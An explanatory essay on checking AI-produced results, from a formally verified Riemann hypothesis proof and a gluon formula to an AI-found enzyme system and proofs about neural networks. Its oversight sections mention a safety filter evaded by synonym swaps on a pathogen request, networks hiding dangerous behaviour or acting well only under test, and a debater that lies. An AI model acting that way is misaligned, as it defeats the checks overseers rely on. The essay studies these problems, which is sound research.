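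People had worked out the proof's overall structure within days. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated guide, divides it into one hard estimate and two familiar steps. The estimate limits the size of a certain weighted sum over prime powers. Every zero of zeta adds a wave to this sum, and if the zero's real part is *β*, the wave grows roughly like *x*^*β*. A zero with real part 0.6 would produce waves of about 10⁶⁰ at *x* = 10¹⁰⁰, where the estimate can limit the sum to less than 10⁵¹. Similar limits hold on long stretches of *x* arbitrarily far out, so no such zero can exist.

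Zeros also come in mirror-image pairs around the center line, so if none lie to the right of it, none lie to the left.

Many number theorists could read these two steps. The theta lifts and most of the 60,000 pages belong to the estimate. Rubinstein's own guide, a 265-page draft that he wrote with Claude, Codex and Gemini, gets about as far. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality and two smaller estimates. It proves the smaller estimates from published theorems but reduces the main inequality to 13 numbered hypotheses, none of which it proves outright, and takes some of what it needs from the Lean code. It works through only the simplest case in full.

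The kernels have not checked the English in either guide. As with OpenAI's result on fluid flow, the written argument may differ from the one in the Lean files. Human number theorists will have to catch such errors in the usual way, but they can now compare each claim with a formal version they know to be correct.

*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) said on November 24 that the proof was still too long, broad and rough for anyone to judge whether its ideas would be useful elsewhere. Around the same time, Sahay, Sawin and Silberman proposed a Polymath project, an open online collaboration, partly to produce a human-readable proof. Torres cites the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who expects distilling the ideas to take years. As of late November, nobody had published a complete proof for human readers.

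### Is a certificate enough?

The certificate is better evidence that the theorem is true than refereeing would have been. On the day of Alpöge's release, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, which Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Masullo's draft was easier to read than Alpöge's proof, but an expert had been reading it for months without reaching a verdict. About eight hours after posting it, Vakil reported that several people using AI models had found problems in it. Masullo considers the draft far from ready.

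People can also use a theorem they don't understand. For example, a decades-old test can prove that a 300-digit number is prime with fewer than a million runs of a quick calculation, provided that the hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions is true. The new theorems remove that condition, and people can use the test without knowing how the theorems work. Langley (2026), in *We have proof automation now*, similarly argues that once the statement about a program is right, the contents of its proof hardly matter. Engineers on seL4, a verified operating-system core, spent about ten times as long on proofs as on designing and writing the code, and AI could take over most of the proof work.

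Fukui concludes that the real review now happens when the formal statement is written. On this view, the people who vetted Mathlib's definition refereed Alpöge's theorem years before it existed. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a proof, still requires publication, a two-year wait and general acceptance by mathematicians. Fukui considers these rules outdated for problems with an agreed formal statement.

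The argument holds for famous problems that an existing library can express. Fukui concedes that most mathematics is not like this, and also describes an "understanding debt" that arises because people can apply a method to new problems only once somebody has understood it. Landymore is blunter, calling the proof "basically incomprehensible" and doubting its usefulness. The primality test shows that the doubt about usefulness is overstated.

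The objection is stronger when it is about control. Alpöge expects his method to cover a still more general version of the hypothesis. Mathematicians who understood the method could judge whether he is likely to be right, but if they know only that the kernels accepted the proof, they have to wait for another one. Understanding the method could also help them predict what the system that found it will be able to do next, while the kernels' result doesn't. The checks worked perfectly but gave no warning that a proof was near. A week before the announcement, forecasters expected one around 2035, and Terence Tao had recently suggested 2050.

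Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, argues that the methods behind the result should extend to anything people can definitely test, including improvements to AI itself. Mowshowitz quotes him comparing the announcement to a company producing a huge stock of partly enriched uranium. Williams takes the worry seriously but thinks the ability may not reach far beyond mathematics and coding. Nobody can settle this disagreement from the kernels' logs. Knowing how much of the proof is new and how much recombines theorems people had already published would help. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio told Quanta Magazine that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years, and Rubinstein has begun a census of the published results it uses.

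## Claims about nature: a gluon formula and an unexplained enzyme system

Kernels could certify the Riemann hypothesis because its truth depends only on definitions and axioms. A claim about the physical world also depends on facts that a kernel cannot check. In February 2026, an OpenAI model proposed a formula in particle physics, and physicists verified it in about a week. In September, Anthropic's agents found an unusual pattern in the DNA of viruses, and five weeks later nobody knew what it was for.

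### An amplitude that physicists thought was zero

Gluons carry the strong force, which holds atomic nuclei together. When gluons collide, quantum theory gives only the probability of each outcome. Physicists find that probability by calculating a number called a scattering amplitude and squaring its size. If an outcome can happen in two ways, each with amplitude 0.3, the total amplitude is 0.6 and the probability is 0.36, four times that of either way alone. Amplitudes can also be negative, so they can cancel. If the two amplitudes are 0.3 and −0.3, the total is zero and the outcome never happens.

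Physicists draw each way gluons can interact as a Feynman diagram and add up the contributions. The simplest approximation, called "tree level", uses only diagrams without closed loops. At this level, six gluons still require 220 diagrams and ten require more than ten million, though the contributions often largely cancel. In 1986 Stephen Parke and Tomasz Taylor found a single-term formula that works for any number of gluons, provided that exactly two of them have negative helicity (one of a gluon's two possible spin orientations).

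The standard argument gives zero when only one gluon is negative. A nonzero result requires pairing each gluon's polarization, which describes the orientation of its field, with another polarization or with a momentum. Physicists can choose the polarizations so that every pair of them gives zero. Each of the *n* gluons' polarizations then needs a momentum, but a tree diagram supplies at most *n* − 2.

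Guevara, Lupsasca and colleagues (2026), in *Single-minus gluon tree amplitudes are nonzero*, found an exception. Choosing the polarizations this way involves dividing by numbers that can be zero. A gluon's momentum can be split into two pairs of numbers, and the division fails when all the gluons' first pairs point in the same direction. The second pairs can still point in different directions, so physicists call this case half-collinear.

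### From 32 terms to four factors

In the half-collinear case, the interesting part of the amplitude depends only on the second pairs, which we can picture as arrows on a sheet of paper. The human authors calculated it by hand for up to six gluons. For four gluons, of which the first is negative, they got

½ [*s*(2, 3) *s*(4, 1) + *s*(1, 2) *s*(3, 4)].

Here *s*(*i*, *j*) is +1 if arrow *j* lies on one side of arrow *i* and −1 if it lies on the other. For arrows (*x*ᵢ, *y*ᵢ) and (*x*ⱼ, *y*ⱼ), it is the sign of *y*ᵢ*x*ⱼ − *x*ᵢ*y*ⱼ.

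GPT-5.2 Pro then found much shorter forms for a narrower region, in which the negative gluon decays into all the others. For four gluons, the short form is

¼ [*s*(1, 2) + *s*(2, 3)] [*s*(3, 4) + *s*(4, 1)].

For example, let the arrows be (−3, −1), (1, 2), (1, 0) and (1, −1), which add up to zero, as momentum conservation requires. All four signs are then +1, and both expressions equal 1. The two expressions agree only if *s*(1, 2) = *s*(2, 3) or *s*(3, 4) = *s*(4, 1). One of these always holds in the decay region, but both can fail elsewhere. The saving grows quickly with the number of gluons:

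| Gluons | Terms in the hand calculation | Factors in the short form |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 8 | 3 |
| 6 | 32 | 4 |

From these four cases the model guessed a formula for every *n*. The amplitude is the product, for *m* from 2 to *n* − 1, of the factors

½ [*s*(*m*, *m* + 1) + *s*(1, 2…*m*)],

where *s*(1, 2…*m*) compares arrow 1 with the sum of arrows 2 to *m*. Each factor is 1, 0 or −1, so the whole amplitude is too. Nima Arkani-Hamed, a physicist at the Institute for Advanced Study who had been curious about these processes for about 15 years, commented that finding simple formulas had always been "fiddly" and that he had long thought computers might automate it.

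### Twelve hours for a proof and a week to check it

Four cases are weak evidence for a formula that covers infinitely many. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑5.2 derives a new result in theoretical physics* (2026), an internal version of the model then worked on the problem for about 12 hours, arrived at the same formula and proved it.

The proof starts from a recursion, a rule that builds an amplitude from smaller groups of gluons by adding the contributions from every way of grouping them. In the decay region, every grouping contributes zero except the one in which each gluon is in a group by itself, and that grouping gives exactly the product in the formula.

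The groupings vanish because any row of numbers that are not all equal can be cut at a place where the step across the cut goes in the same direction as the change in average from the left part to the right. For example, the row 5, 1, 4 can be cut after the 5, where the step goes down to 1 and the average falls from 5 to 2.5.

We can show that such a place always exists by multiplying the step at each cut by the change in average and by the number of entries on each side, then adding the results. For the row 5, 1, 4, the total is (−4)(−2.5)(1 × 2) + (3)(1)(2 × 1) = 26. The total always equals the variance of the row times the square of its length, which is positive, so at least one cut must contribute a positive amount. In the proof, the entries also have positive weights, but the argument is the same, and a reader can check it without knowing anything about gluons.

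Harvard (2026) reported that the authors needed another week to take the proof apart, redo the calculations by hand and write the paper. The physicists confirmed that the formula satisfies the Berends–Giele recursion, a standard method for building tree amplitudes. They also tested properties that every such amplitude must have. For example, when the energy of a positive gluon falls to zero, the amplitude must become the amplitude for the remaining gluons multiplied by a known factor. The amplitudes for certain orderings of the gluons must also add up to zero. With the four arrows above, the orders 1234, 1342 and 1423 give 1, 0 and −1.

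These tests were worth running even though the formula had a proof. The hand calculations and the proof rely on the same recursion, so a mistake in the recursion could have affected both. The rules about low energies and orderings come from other parts of the theory and would probably have exposed such a mistake.

If four physicists worked full time for five days, the result took 20 person-days of human labor after the proof, compared with about 3.5 per accepted proof in First Proof's June round. But that week included writing the paper, and the physicists already knew the problem. They published only this success, so their success rate is unknown.

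Two of the five authors worked for OpenAI, but other specialists have since discussed the result. *The facts on quantum self-dual Einstein gravity and self-dual Yang-Mills theory* (2026), published in August, rederives the zero for ordinary momenta and cites the nonzero half-collinear amplitudes as an exception. The first paper also made the next result easier to find. OpenAI's *Extending single minus amplitudes to gravitons* describes how the company gave GPT-5.2 Pro that paper and asked for the corresponding amplitudes for gravitons, the hypothetical particles of gravity. *Single-minus graviton tree amplitudes are nonzero* (2026) followed in March.

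### What the gluon proof assumes

The proof shows that the formula follows at tree level from Yang–Mills theory, the accepted mathematical description of gluons, but it cannot show that real gluons behave as the theory predicts. If experiments led physicists to replace Yang–Mills theory, the formula would still be a correct theorem about the old theory, but it might no longer describe gluons.

An experiment could not test this formula directly. With real momenta in ordinary space-time, the second pairs line up whenever the first ones do. Gluons can be half-collinear only if their momenta are complex or they are in Klein space, which has two dimensions of time and two of space. The authors are interested in what they can learn from the formula about the theory's structure. For instance, it may resolve a puzzle about a simplified version of Yang–Mills theory: the simplified theory's classical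 equations have a rich set of solutions, although its tree diagrams had seemed to give almost nothing.

The physicists could spend their week checking the claim by reading because other people had already tested the underlying physics. Guevara and colleagues note that the Standard Model, which includes the theory of gluons, agrees with experiment to 14 decimal places in its best case, and that reaching this agreement took more than half a century of calculation.

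### The enzyme system

Nobody had a theory from which to derive the answer for the DNA pattern that Anthropic announced on September 23. The company's researchers had given Claude one instruction, to find new systems built around reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Bacteria often use these enzymes to defend themselves against viruses.

Constantin (2026), in *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown*, describes how the agents narrowed the search:

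| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Protein clusters in the database | 1.9 billion |
| Clusters of reverse transcriptases found | about 200,000 |
| Candidate families of partner genes scored | 3,564 |
| Reports for people to review | 19 |

The search took 21.5 hours and 949 agent sessions, without human input. One agent planned and ran each task, and a second reviewed it. The main finding came from a side investigation. An agent was reading the raw DNA next to an unusual enzyme gene when it wrote that it could see a repeating pattern "by eye". It counted the repeats, compared them with known systems and searched the literature before filing a report.

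The system occurs in phages, viruses that infect bacteria. It consists of the enzyme's gene, a partner gene and a row of 3 to 21 similar units, each about 200 DNA letters long. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues call it ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases, in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*.

The repeats drew attention because they resemble CRISPR. Bacteria with CRISPR store pieces of viral DNA between short repeats and copy them into RNA, which guides an enzyme to cut matching DNA. Scientists now use this system to edit genes. Researchers first noticed CRISPR repeats in 1987 but did not show until 2007 that CRISPR protects bacteria from viruses. ART lacks the genes that normally accompany CRISPR.

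### What the laboratory could confirm

Some claims about ART were easy to check. Anyone with the sequence can count the repeats. Anthropic's scientists also found that the viruses copy the row of repeats into a set of distinct short RNAs. In published data from one phage, these made up as much as 8 percent of the virus's RNA 15 minutes after infection. The virus therefore uses the repeats in some way. The remaining questions need new experiments:

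| Claim | Evidence needed | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The DNA contains the repeats | The sequence | Confirmed |
| The virus copies them into short RNAs | RNA from infected bacteria | Confirmed by Anthropic |
| The enzyme is active | A test of what it produces | Not shown |
| The short RNAs direct the enzyme | Tests with altered or missing RNAs | Suggested, not shown |
| The system can edit genes | Changed DNA in living cells | No evidence |

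Yoon and colleagues posted their paper on a public preprint server on October 11. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system* (2026) still described the system's function as unknown in a version dated October 28.

Comparisons with known systems can suggest a function but not establish one, because similar parts do different jobs. Researchers at the McGovern Institute at MIT had earlier found another family of phage systems with CRISPR-like repeats, which do encode RNA guides. Tang, Žedaveinytė and Burman, in *Protein-primed homopolymer synthesis by an antiviral reverse transcriptase*, studied a reverse transcriptase that defends bacteria by making long strings of a single DNA letter. *Antiviral reverse transcriptases reveal the evolutionary origin of telomerase* describes a relative that uses an RNA to make repeating DNA. ART's short RNAs could therefore be guides, templates or something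 else. Tang and colleagues needed detailed images of their enzyme's structure, biochemical tests and experiments in living cells to work out what it did.

This is why some biologists objected to the word "discovery". *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, mentions a biologist's widely shared post arguing that finding a strange cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part. Feng Zhang, a pioneer of CRISPR gene editing, was more positive and called the work "genuinely intriguing". The two judgments are compatible because the agents found something that deserves study, but the work of explaining it has barely begun.

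### Who found it first

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist, says his team had studied the same enzymes for four years and had known about the repeats for more than a year. The team had published nothing about them. The team had used Claude to write code and draft manuscripts, and had shared unpublished information with it. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026), Mestre was concerned that Anthropic had used this information to train later models. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on user transcripts, that its molecular biology team has no access to them, and that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system.

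Mestre does not accuse the company of deliberate copying and says he cannot prove that it used his work. *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (Recul, 2026) reports that he thinks it more plausible that the search relied on more existing knowledge and human direction than the word "autonomous" suggests. Yoon and colleagues partly answer him with the session transcripts, which show Claude recognizing the repeats while it examined the DNA. They also traced this recognition to internal signals in the model that respond to repeated DNA. The transcripts can't show who saw the pattern first, and outsiders can't compare the two findings until Mestre's team publishes.

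The dispute has little bearing on whether the pattern is real. If Mestre is right, ART is a rediscovery, like many of the Erdős answers, and the earlier observation makes it less likely that the pattern is an error. Neither side has shown what the system does.

### Stalls caused by laboratory time

Verification of the suggestion that short RNAs direct the enzyme has stalled. Proofs usually stall because they lack an expert reader or depend on a step that nobody can confirm. Here, even an expert who read the whole paper could not tell whether the suggestion is correct, because nobody has made the observations that would settle it.

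Faster searches make the imbalance worse. If one scientist needed a year to find out what each reported system does, the 19 reports from a single run would take 19 years to work through, and those from a month of continuous runs would take more than 600 years. People would have to leave most of the reports untested, and no kernel can check their judgment about which ones to test.

Wrong claims about function also take a lot of work to reject, unlike faulty formal proofs. An enzyme that does nothing in a test tube may only be missing a partner or the right conditions. Researchers may need several failed experiments before they can reasonably give up on an idea, so rejecting a wrong claim can take longer than accepting a correct one.

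Automation could remove some of this delay. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that Claude may one day run laboratory equipment, though people do all the lab work today. Existing data can sometimes replace an experiment, as when the published phage data answered a question about ART's RNAs. But bacteria still need time to grow and infections to run their course. If the AI system also ran the experiments, people would have to check that it had done them and reported the results accurately.

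### Why a kernel cannot settle what an enzyme does

Someone might hope to get around the laboratory by formalizing the argument. According to Constantin, Anthropic says that only a handful of known systems share ART's set of features, and that all of them can cut, copy or paste DNA. It is easy to turn this into a proof that ART can do so too:

```
theorem art_acts (System : Type) (art : System)
    (HasFeatures ActsOnDNA : System → Prop)
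    (seen : HasFeatures art)
    (rule : ∀ s, HasFeatures s → ActsOnDNA s) :
    ActsOnDNA art :=
  rule art seen
```

Lean accepts the theorem that if ART has the features, and every system with those features acts on DNA, then ART acts on DNA. This theorem holds whatever ART does in a cell. The first premise comes from reading the sequence. The second is a generalization from the handful of known systems, and ART could be an exception. Suppose five systems are known, and one in five of all such systems does not act on DNA. The chance that all five known systems act on DNA would still be about a third (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

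More examples would make the rule more probable but wouldn't prove it for the next system. The Ramanujan Machine's formulas also began as patterns in data, but mathematicians could prove them because they concern objects that people define completely. ART has no such definition, and biologists have described only part of it and learn the rest by experiment.

Scientists are far from being able to derive the enzyme's behavior inside an infected cell from the laws of physics, the way they can derive the gluon formula from Yang–Mills theory. Even if they could, they would still have to measure the cell's actual contents to use as input for the calculation.

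## Proving facts about a neural network itself

Unlike biologists studying ART, the developers of a neural network have a complete description of it. They know all its weights, so they can calculate its output for any input. If the inputs and correct answers are exactly defined, people can prove a statement such as "this network is right on at least 95 percent of inputs". Of the cases so far, this is the closest to oversight, because the theorem is about an AI system. The pattern people look for is the network's mechanism, the procedure its weights carry out. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that studies such mechanisms.

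In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues used one mechanism to prove how well networks perform. They trained 151 small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each network has one layer and about 8,300 parameters.

There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. The simplest proof is to run the network on all of them and count the right answers. This gives the exact accuracy, 99.92 percent on average, and takes about 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) arithmetic operations. The team limited inputs to four numbers because brute force was not feasible for longer ones. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 words and word parts has about 10⁴⁷ possible prompts of length ten.

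### How the mechanism shortens the proof

A transformer uses attention to set how much each part of the input contributes to the output. In these networks, raising a number by 1 multiplies its attention by about 3.4. If the input is 10, 12, 7, 9, the 12 gets about 90 percent of the attention. The network then copies the numbers into its output in proportion to their attention, so 12 gets the highest score. The order of the numbers hardly matters.

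Gross and colleagues used this structure to avoid checking most of the inputs. In the input 3, 50, 20, 7, for example, the 7 needs separate treatment because the network gives its answer from the last position. Suppose the 50 and the 7 together leave some wrong answer 10 points behind the right one, each 3 brings it 2 points closer, and each 20 brings it 4 points closer. The wrong answer is then 6 points behind with two 3s, 2 points behind with two 20s, and 4 points behind, exactly halfway, with one of each. So if the network is right on both inputs with a repeated number, it must also be right on the mixed one.

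So the proof only has to cover inputs with at most three different numbers, which cuts the number of cases from 64⁴ to roughly 64³. Doing some calculations once and reusing them reduces the work further. This proof takes about four million times fewer operations than brute force, but it guarantees a lower accuracy because it counts an input as wrong whenever it can't show that the answer is right.

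Even shorter proofs put all the numbers well below the largest into one group and assume that the network meets the worst of them. This can be very wasteful. Suppose two parts of a network contribute 0 and 10 points for one input, and 10 and 0 for another. The total is always 10, but adding the worst case for each part gives 0. Gross and colleagues reduced this loss by moving the predictable portion of one part into the other before taking the worst cases, which doubled the guarantee:

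| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9 percent |
| Inputs with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3 percent |
| Small numbers grouped | 2²¹ | 70.2 percent |
| Small numbers grouped, worst cases added separately | 2²¹ | 34.9 percent |

The team tried 102 proof strategies on all 151 networks and tested the approach on another 604 networks with inputs of various lengths. Shorter proofs generally gave looser bounds, meaning guarantees further below the true accuracy. Among proofs of similar length, bounds tended to be tighter for networks that fit the simplified description more closely.

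### Proofs as a test of explanations

Each of these proofs has two parts. People first prove that a program never outputs a figure higher than a network's true accuracy, whatever the network's weights. A computer then runs the program on a particular network. If the human proof is correct, it covers every network of the same design, so the human labor per accepted result falls with each new network, much as it did when one theorem covered many of the Ramanujan Machine's formulas.

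A mistaken idea about the mechanism can make the bound looser but cannot make it false, just as a faulty proof search cannot make Lean's kernel accept a false theorem. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore treats compact proofs as a way to grade explanations from any source for accuracy and simplicity.

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024), Wu, Jaburi and colleagues used proofs this way to examine two earlier papers' conflicting accounts of how small networks learn to combine permutations. They could not get a useful guarantee from either account. They then found structure that both papers had missed, and their new explanation guaranteed at least 95 percent accuracy for 45 percent of the networks they trained on permutations of five objects. The proof ran three times as fast as brute force. For the other 55 percent of the networks, the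 explanation was incomplete or the proof was too crude to guarantee that accuracy.

The transformers that Gross and colleagues studied had no multilayer perceptron (MLP), a component whose neurons each add up their inputs and replace a negative total with zero. MLPs hold a large share of a language model's parameters. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studies an MLP with 512 neurons in a network that adds whole numbers and gives the remainder after division by 59. The researchers found that the neurons approximate the area under a curve, each supplying one thin rectangle. School calculus limits the error of this approximation, so they could bound the layer's error without running all 3,481 pairs of inputs.

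### Why noise makes the bounds loose

The mechanism found in a network never accounts for all of its weights. The remainder looks like noise, and in practice it has little effect because its contributions mostly cancel. But a proof has to allow for the worst case unless someone can show why they cancel.

Suppose each of the 100 values in one layer has an error of about 0.01. Each value in the next layer is the sum of all 100, after multiplying each by 0.1 or −0.1. If the errors are unrelated, the new error is again about 0.01. If they all push in the same direction, it is 100 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.1. The gap grows with every layer:

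| Layers passed | Typical error | Worst-case bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 10 |

If the right answer leads by 5 points, the network will almost never make a mistake, but after three layers the proof guarantees nothing. Gross and colleagues had the same problem within a single layer, where attention depends on several matrices multiplied together. Simplifying each matrix separately made the worst-case error orders of magnitude larger than the real one, so the guarantee became trivial. Multiplying the matrices first would have avoided this but made the proof longer.

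Large language models have dozens of layers, so this problem should be far worse for them. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation a person could read of why the errors don't add up. If so, the AI systems that now write millions of lines of Lean could construct these proofs, but often couldn't make them short.

### Larger networks, weaker guarantees

Until recently, people had to design a proof by hand for each new kind of network and task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026), a paper with Gross among its contributors, describes a general recipe that could replace this work. It starts from a crosscoder, a second network trained to describe the first one's internal values as combinations of a few features. Given a crosscoder, the recipe produces a bound layer by layer:

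error after this layer ≤ *K* × error before it + new error.

Here *K* is the most that the layer can magnify a difference, so the bound can grow as in the noise example. For a 33-million-parameter language model that writes simple children's stories, the bound for the whole model was vacuous, meaning it excluded nothing, but the recipe gave a meaningful bound within a single MLP layer.

Much of the new error arises when several features affect the same neuron, so the researchers trained crosscoders to concentrate each neuron's input in one feature. This raised the strongest feature's average share of a neuron's input from 30 to 60 percent, and the crosscoders reproduced the model's internal values almost as well as before. The change should make later proofs tighter, though still not tight enough for a whole model.

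In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) asked whether the simplified networks that researchers study in place of a model's layers match those layers. They worked with models as large as Gemma 2 2B, which has more than two billion parameters. In one example, a safety check reads the features active in a request about cultivating a pathogen. After someone replaces a few words with synonyms, the most active features are about workplace culture, and the check lets the request through.

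In tests on GPT-2, an early language model, changing one word to a synonym left only about 8 or 9 of the 20 strongest features in the worst-affected layer. When another model rephrased the whole sentence, about 2 remained. Some of this instability comes from GPT-2 itself, which changed its next-word prediction after 21 percent of the one-word swaps.

Ladner and Althoff then used verification software to prove a limit on how far a stand-in can differ from the real layer for any input close to a given sentence. Retraining one GPT-2 stand-in to lower this limit reduced it by about 90 percent. Even so, only 2 or 3 of the 20 strongest features could be proven to survive every synonym swap. The mismatch was larger in later layers, and attacks on the stand-ins confirmed that the software's weaknesses did not fully explain this. The software cannot yet handle a whole language model.

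*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gives comparable guarantees for vision models. It finds a small part of a network that provably agrees with the whole across a continuous region of inputs. So the guarantees have reached larger networks mainly by covering less:

| Work | Parameters | Subject of the guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Gross and colleagues | about 8,300 | Accuracy on every possible input |
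| *Interactions between crosscoder features* | 33 million | Error within one layer |
| Ladner and Althoff | up to about 2 billion | Match between one layer and its stand-in, near a given sentence |

A person overseeing an AI system would want the whole-network guarantee in the first row for a model larger than any in the table.

### Estimates that people can revise

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that funded the work by Gross and colleagues, is trying to avoid the noise problem by developing heuristic arguments instead of proofs. A heuristic argument gives a best estimate, which can be corrected when someone points out a factor it missed. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) describes the main rule, which is to treat two quantities as unrelated unless there is a known reason for them to be related. The paper poses the open problem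 of turning this rule into an exact procedure that accepts good heuristic arguments without accepting spurious ones.

Twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by 2, are an example. By the prime number theorem, a number near *x* is prime with probability about 1/ln *x*. If whether *n* is prime is independent of whether *n* + 2 is, both are prime with probability about 1/(ln *x*)². Adding this up over all numbers below one million gives an estimate of about 6,247 pairs.

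But the two numbers are related. If *n* is odd, so is *n* + 2, which doubles the estimate. Divisibility by 3 matters too, because one of the numbers *n*, *n* + 2 and *n* + 4 is always a multiple of 3. Allowing for it multiplies the estimate by 3/4. Larger primes bring smaller corrections:

| Relations taken into account | Estimated pairs below one million |
|---|---|
| None | 6,247 |
| Divisibility by 2 | 12,494 |
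| Divisibility by 2 and 3 | 9,370 |
| Divisibility by 2, 3 and 5 | 8,785 |
| Divisibility by every prime | 8,248 |

The true number is 8,169, so the final estimate is about 1 percent too high. No step proves anything about the true number, and the first correction increased the error from 24 to 53 percent. Someone who stopped there would have had a better explanation but a less accurate answer. With the compact proofs, by contrast, an incomplete explanation can only loosen the guarantee.

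For neural networks, the presumption of independence replaces the worst-case column of the noise table with the typical one. The estimate assumes that the errors cancel unless someone has found a reason for them to line up. Gross and colleagues themselves suggest moving from worst-case proofs to guarantees of this kind.

### Competing with random tests

Developers already estimate a model's behavior by testing it on random inputs, but this works badly for rare failures. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* gives the example of a catastrophe that happens only if three independent conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. Its probability is 10⁻¹⁸, so observing it would take about 10¹⁸ random tests. Someone who knows this structure can estimate the three probabilities separately, using about three million tests in total, and multiply them.

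The calculation assumes that the three conditions are independent. If they always occur together, the true probability is one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate. A network trained to hide dangerous behavior might have this kind of link between conditions. ARC replies that such a link must have a cause in the network's structure, and that an explanation can include it. An overseer would still need a way to know that the explanation had left out nothing important, and a heuristic estimate doesn't provide one.

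ARC also refuses to assume that untested inputs resemble tested ones. Suppose a network reads 20 bits and outputs 0 or 1, and a rough argument gives an initial estimate of 0 for its average output. If the network outputs 1 in each of 100 random tests, ordinary sampling gives an estimate of 1. ARC's type of estimator corrects the initial estimate only for the 100 tested inputs, which gives 100/2²⁰, or about 0.0001. It would estimate 1 only if given an explanation of why the network always outputs 1. This caution makes sense for a network that might behave well only when people are testing it, though it seems excessive for an ordinary program.

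ARC expects each of these explanations to be as long as the network itself and possibly just as incomprehensible, so an algorithm would have to turn it into an estimate. People would check the algorithm rather than read the explanation, as they check Lean's kernel. But unlike the kernel, which rejects a bad proof, the algorithm would still produce an estimate from a poor explanation.

### Success on random networks, trouble with trained ones

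In May 2026, the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reported a method that estimates a network's average output without running it and beats random testing for one class of networks. The method passes an approximate probability distribution through the layers. For instance, if the total reaching a neuron follows a standard bell curve and the neuron replaces negative totals with zero, its average output is 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. Getting within about 0.01 of this by random testing would take about 3,400 runs.

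For networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the method sometimes matched the accuracy of random testing with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. It could also estimate some probabilities 100 times smaller than a similar amount of testing could measure, with an error below 30 percent. ARC then announced a public contest to improve on the method, with at least $100,000 in prizes.

These networks had random weights and had learned nothing. Training creates specific relations between neurons, which the method doesn't track. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) hopes to follow a network through training and record each new relation as it forms, but *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (June 2026) says that ARC does not yet fully understand any nontrivial problem of this type.

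Even very small trained networks are hard to analyze. *AlgZoo* (Hilton, 2026) presents a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters. The largest that ARC believes it more or less understands has 32. One with 432 parameters, trained to find the position of the second-largest of ten numbers, is still not well understood despite a substantial effort. Hilton would consider it a major breakthrough just to estimate its accuracy from its weights as efficiently as random testing does. Gross and colleagues proved bounds for networks about 19 times larger, but their method did not have to match the efficiency of random testing, and their networks had a simpler mechanism. Parameter count is only a rough guide to how hard a network is to analyze.

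Some researchers are much more optimistic about large models. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the AI company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that people can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review article, Hilton answered that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of the inner workings of top models. They probably disagree partly about what counts as understanding. Someone can describe what makes a neuron active without being able to calculate how thousands of neurons together produce an answer. Compact proofs could test Cammarata's view, since good descriptions of the neurons should lead to shorter proofs or tighter bounds.

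A model with a trillion parameters is about 120 million times larger than the networks in the 2024 proofs. In *Returning to ARC*, published in August 2026, ARC's returning executive director argues that such a model is more complex than anything mathematicians have explained but not different in kind. ARC plans to find explanations by automated search, much as training finds the networks, and language models already do a growing part of its technical work. The director estimates about a 10 percent chance of achieving ARC's most ambitious goals before AI overtakes human researchers, and says that a failure could become clear within 6 to 12 months.

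Even a perfect estimator would need an exact definition of the behavior it estimates. Finding the largest of four numbers can be defined in one line, but ARC has no exact definition of catastrophic behavior by an AI system acting in the world, and says it has spent very little time on the question recently.

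## Proposals for checking claims that no one can yet state formally

ARC's missing definition is a common problem. Most claims an overseer has to judge, such as "this plan is safe" or "this code does what you want", have no agreed formal statement, so a kernel has nothing to check. Researchers have looked for other ways to keep claims easier to check than to find. Two AI systems can argue until their disagreement narrows to something a person can look up. Training can make a system's answers easier to check. Engineers can describe a system's surroundings mathematically and prove that the system is safe as long as the description is accurate.

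### Debate

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training AI systems by having them compete. Two systems answer the same question and take turns making short statements. A person then decides which system gave the most true and useful information. The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

One of their examples is counting primes. Suppose the question is how many primes there are up to 16. The answer is 6, but Alice, one of the debaters, says 7. She has to divide her total between the two halves of the range. At least one of her two counts must be wrong, and her opponent, Bob, points to it. They repeat this with the half he chose until a single number is left:

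| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 16 | 7 | 6 |
| 9 to 16 | 3 | 2 |
| 13 to 16 | 2 | 1 |
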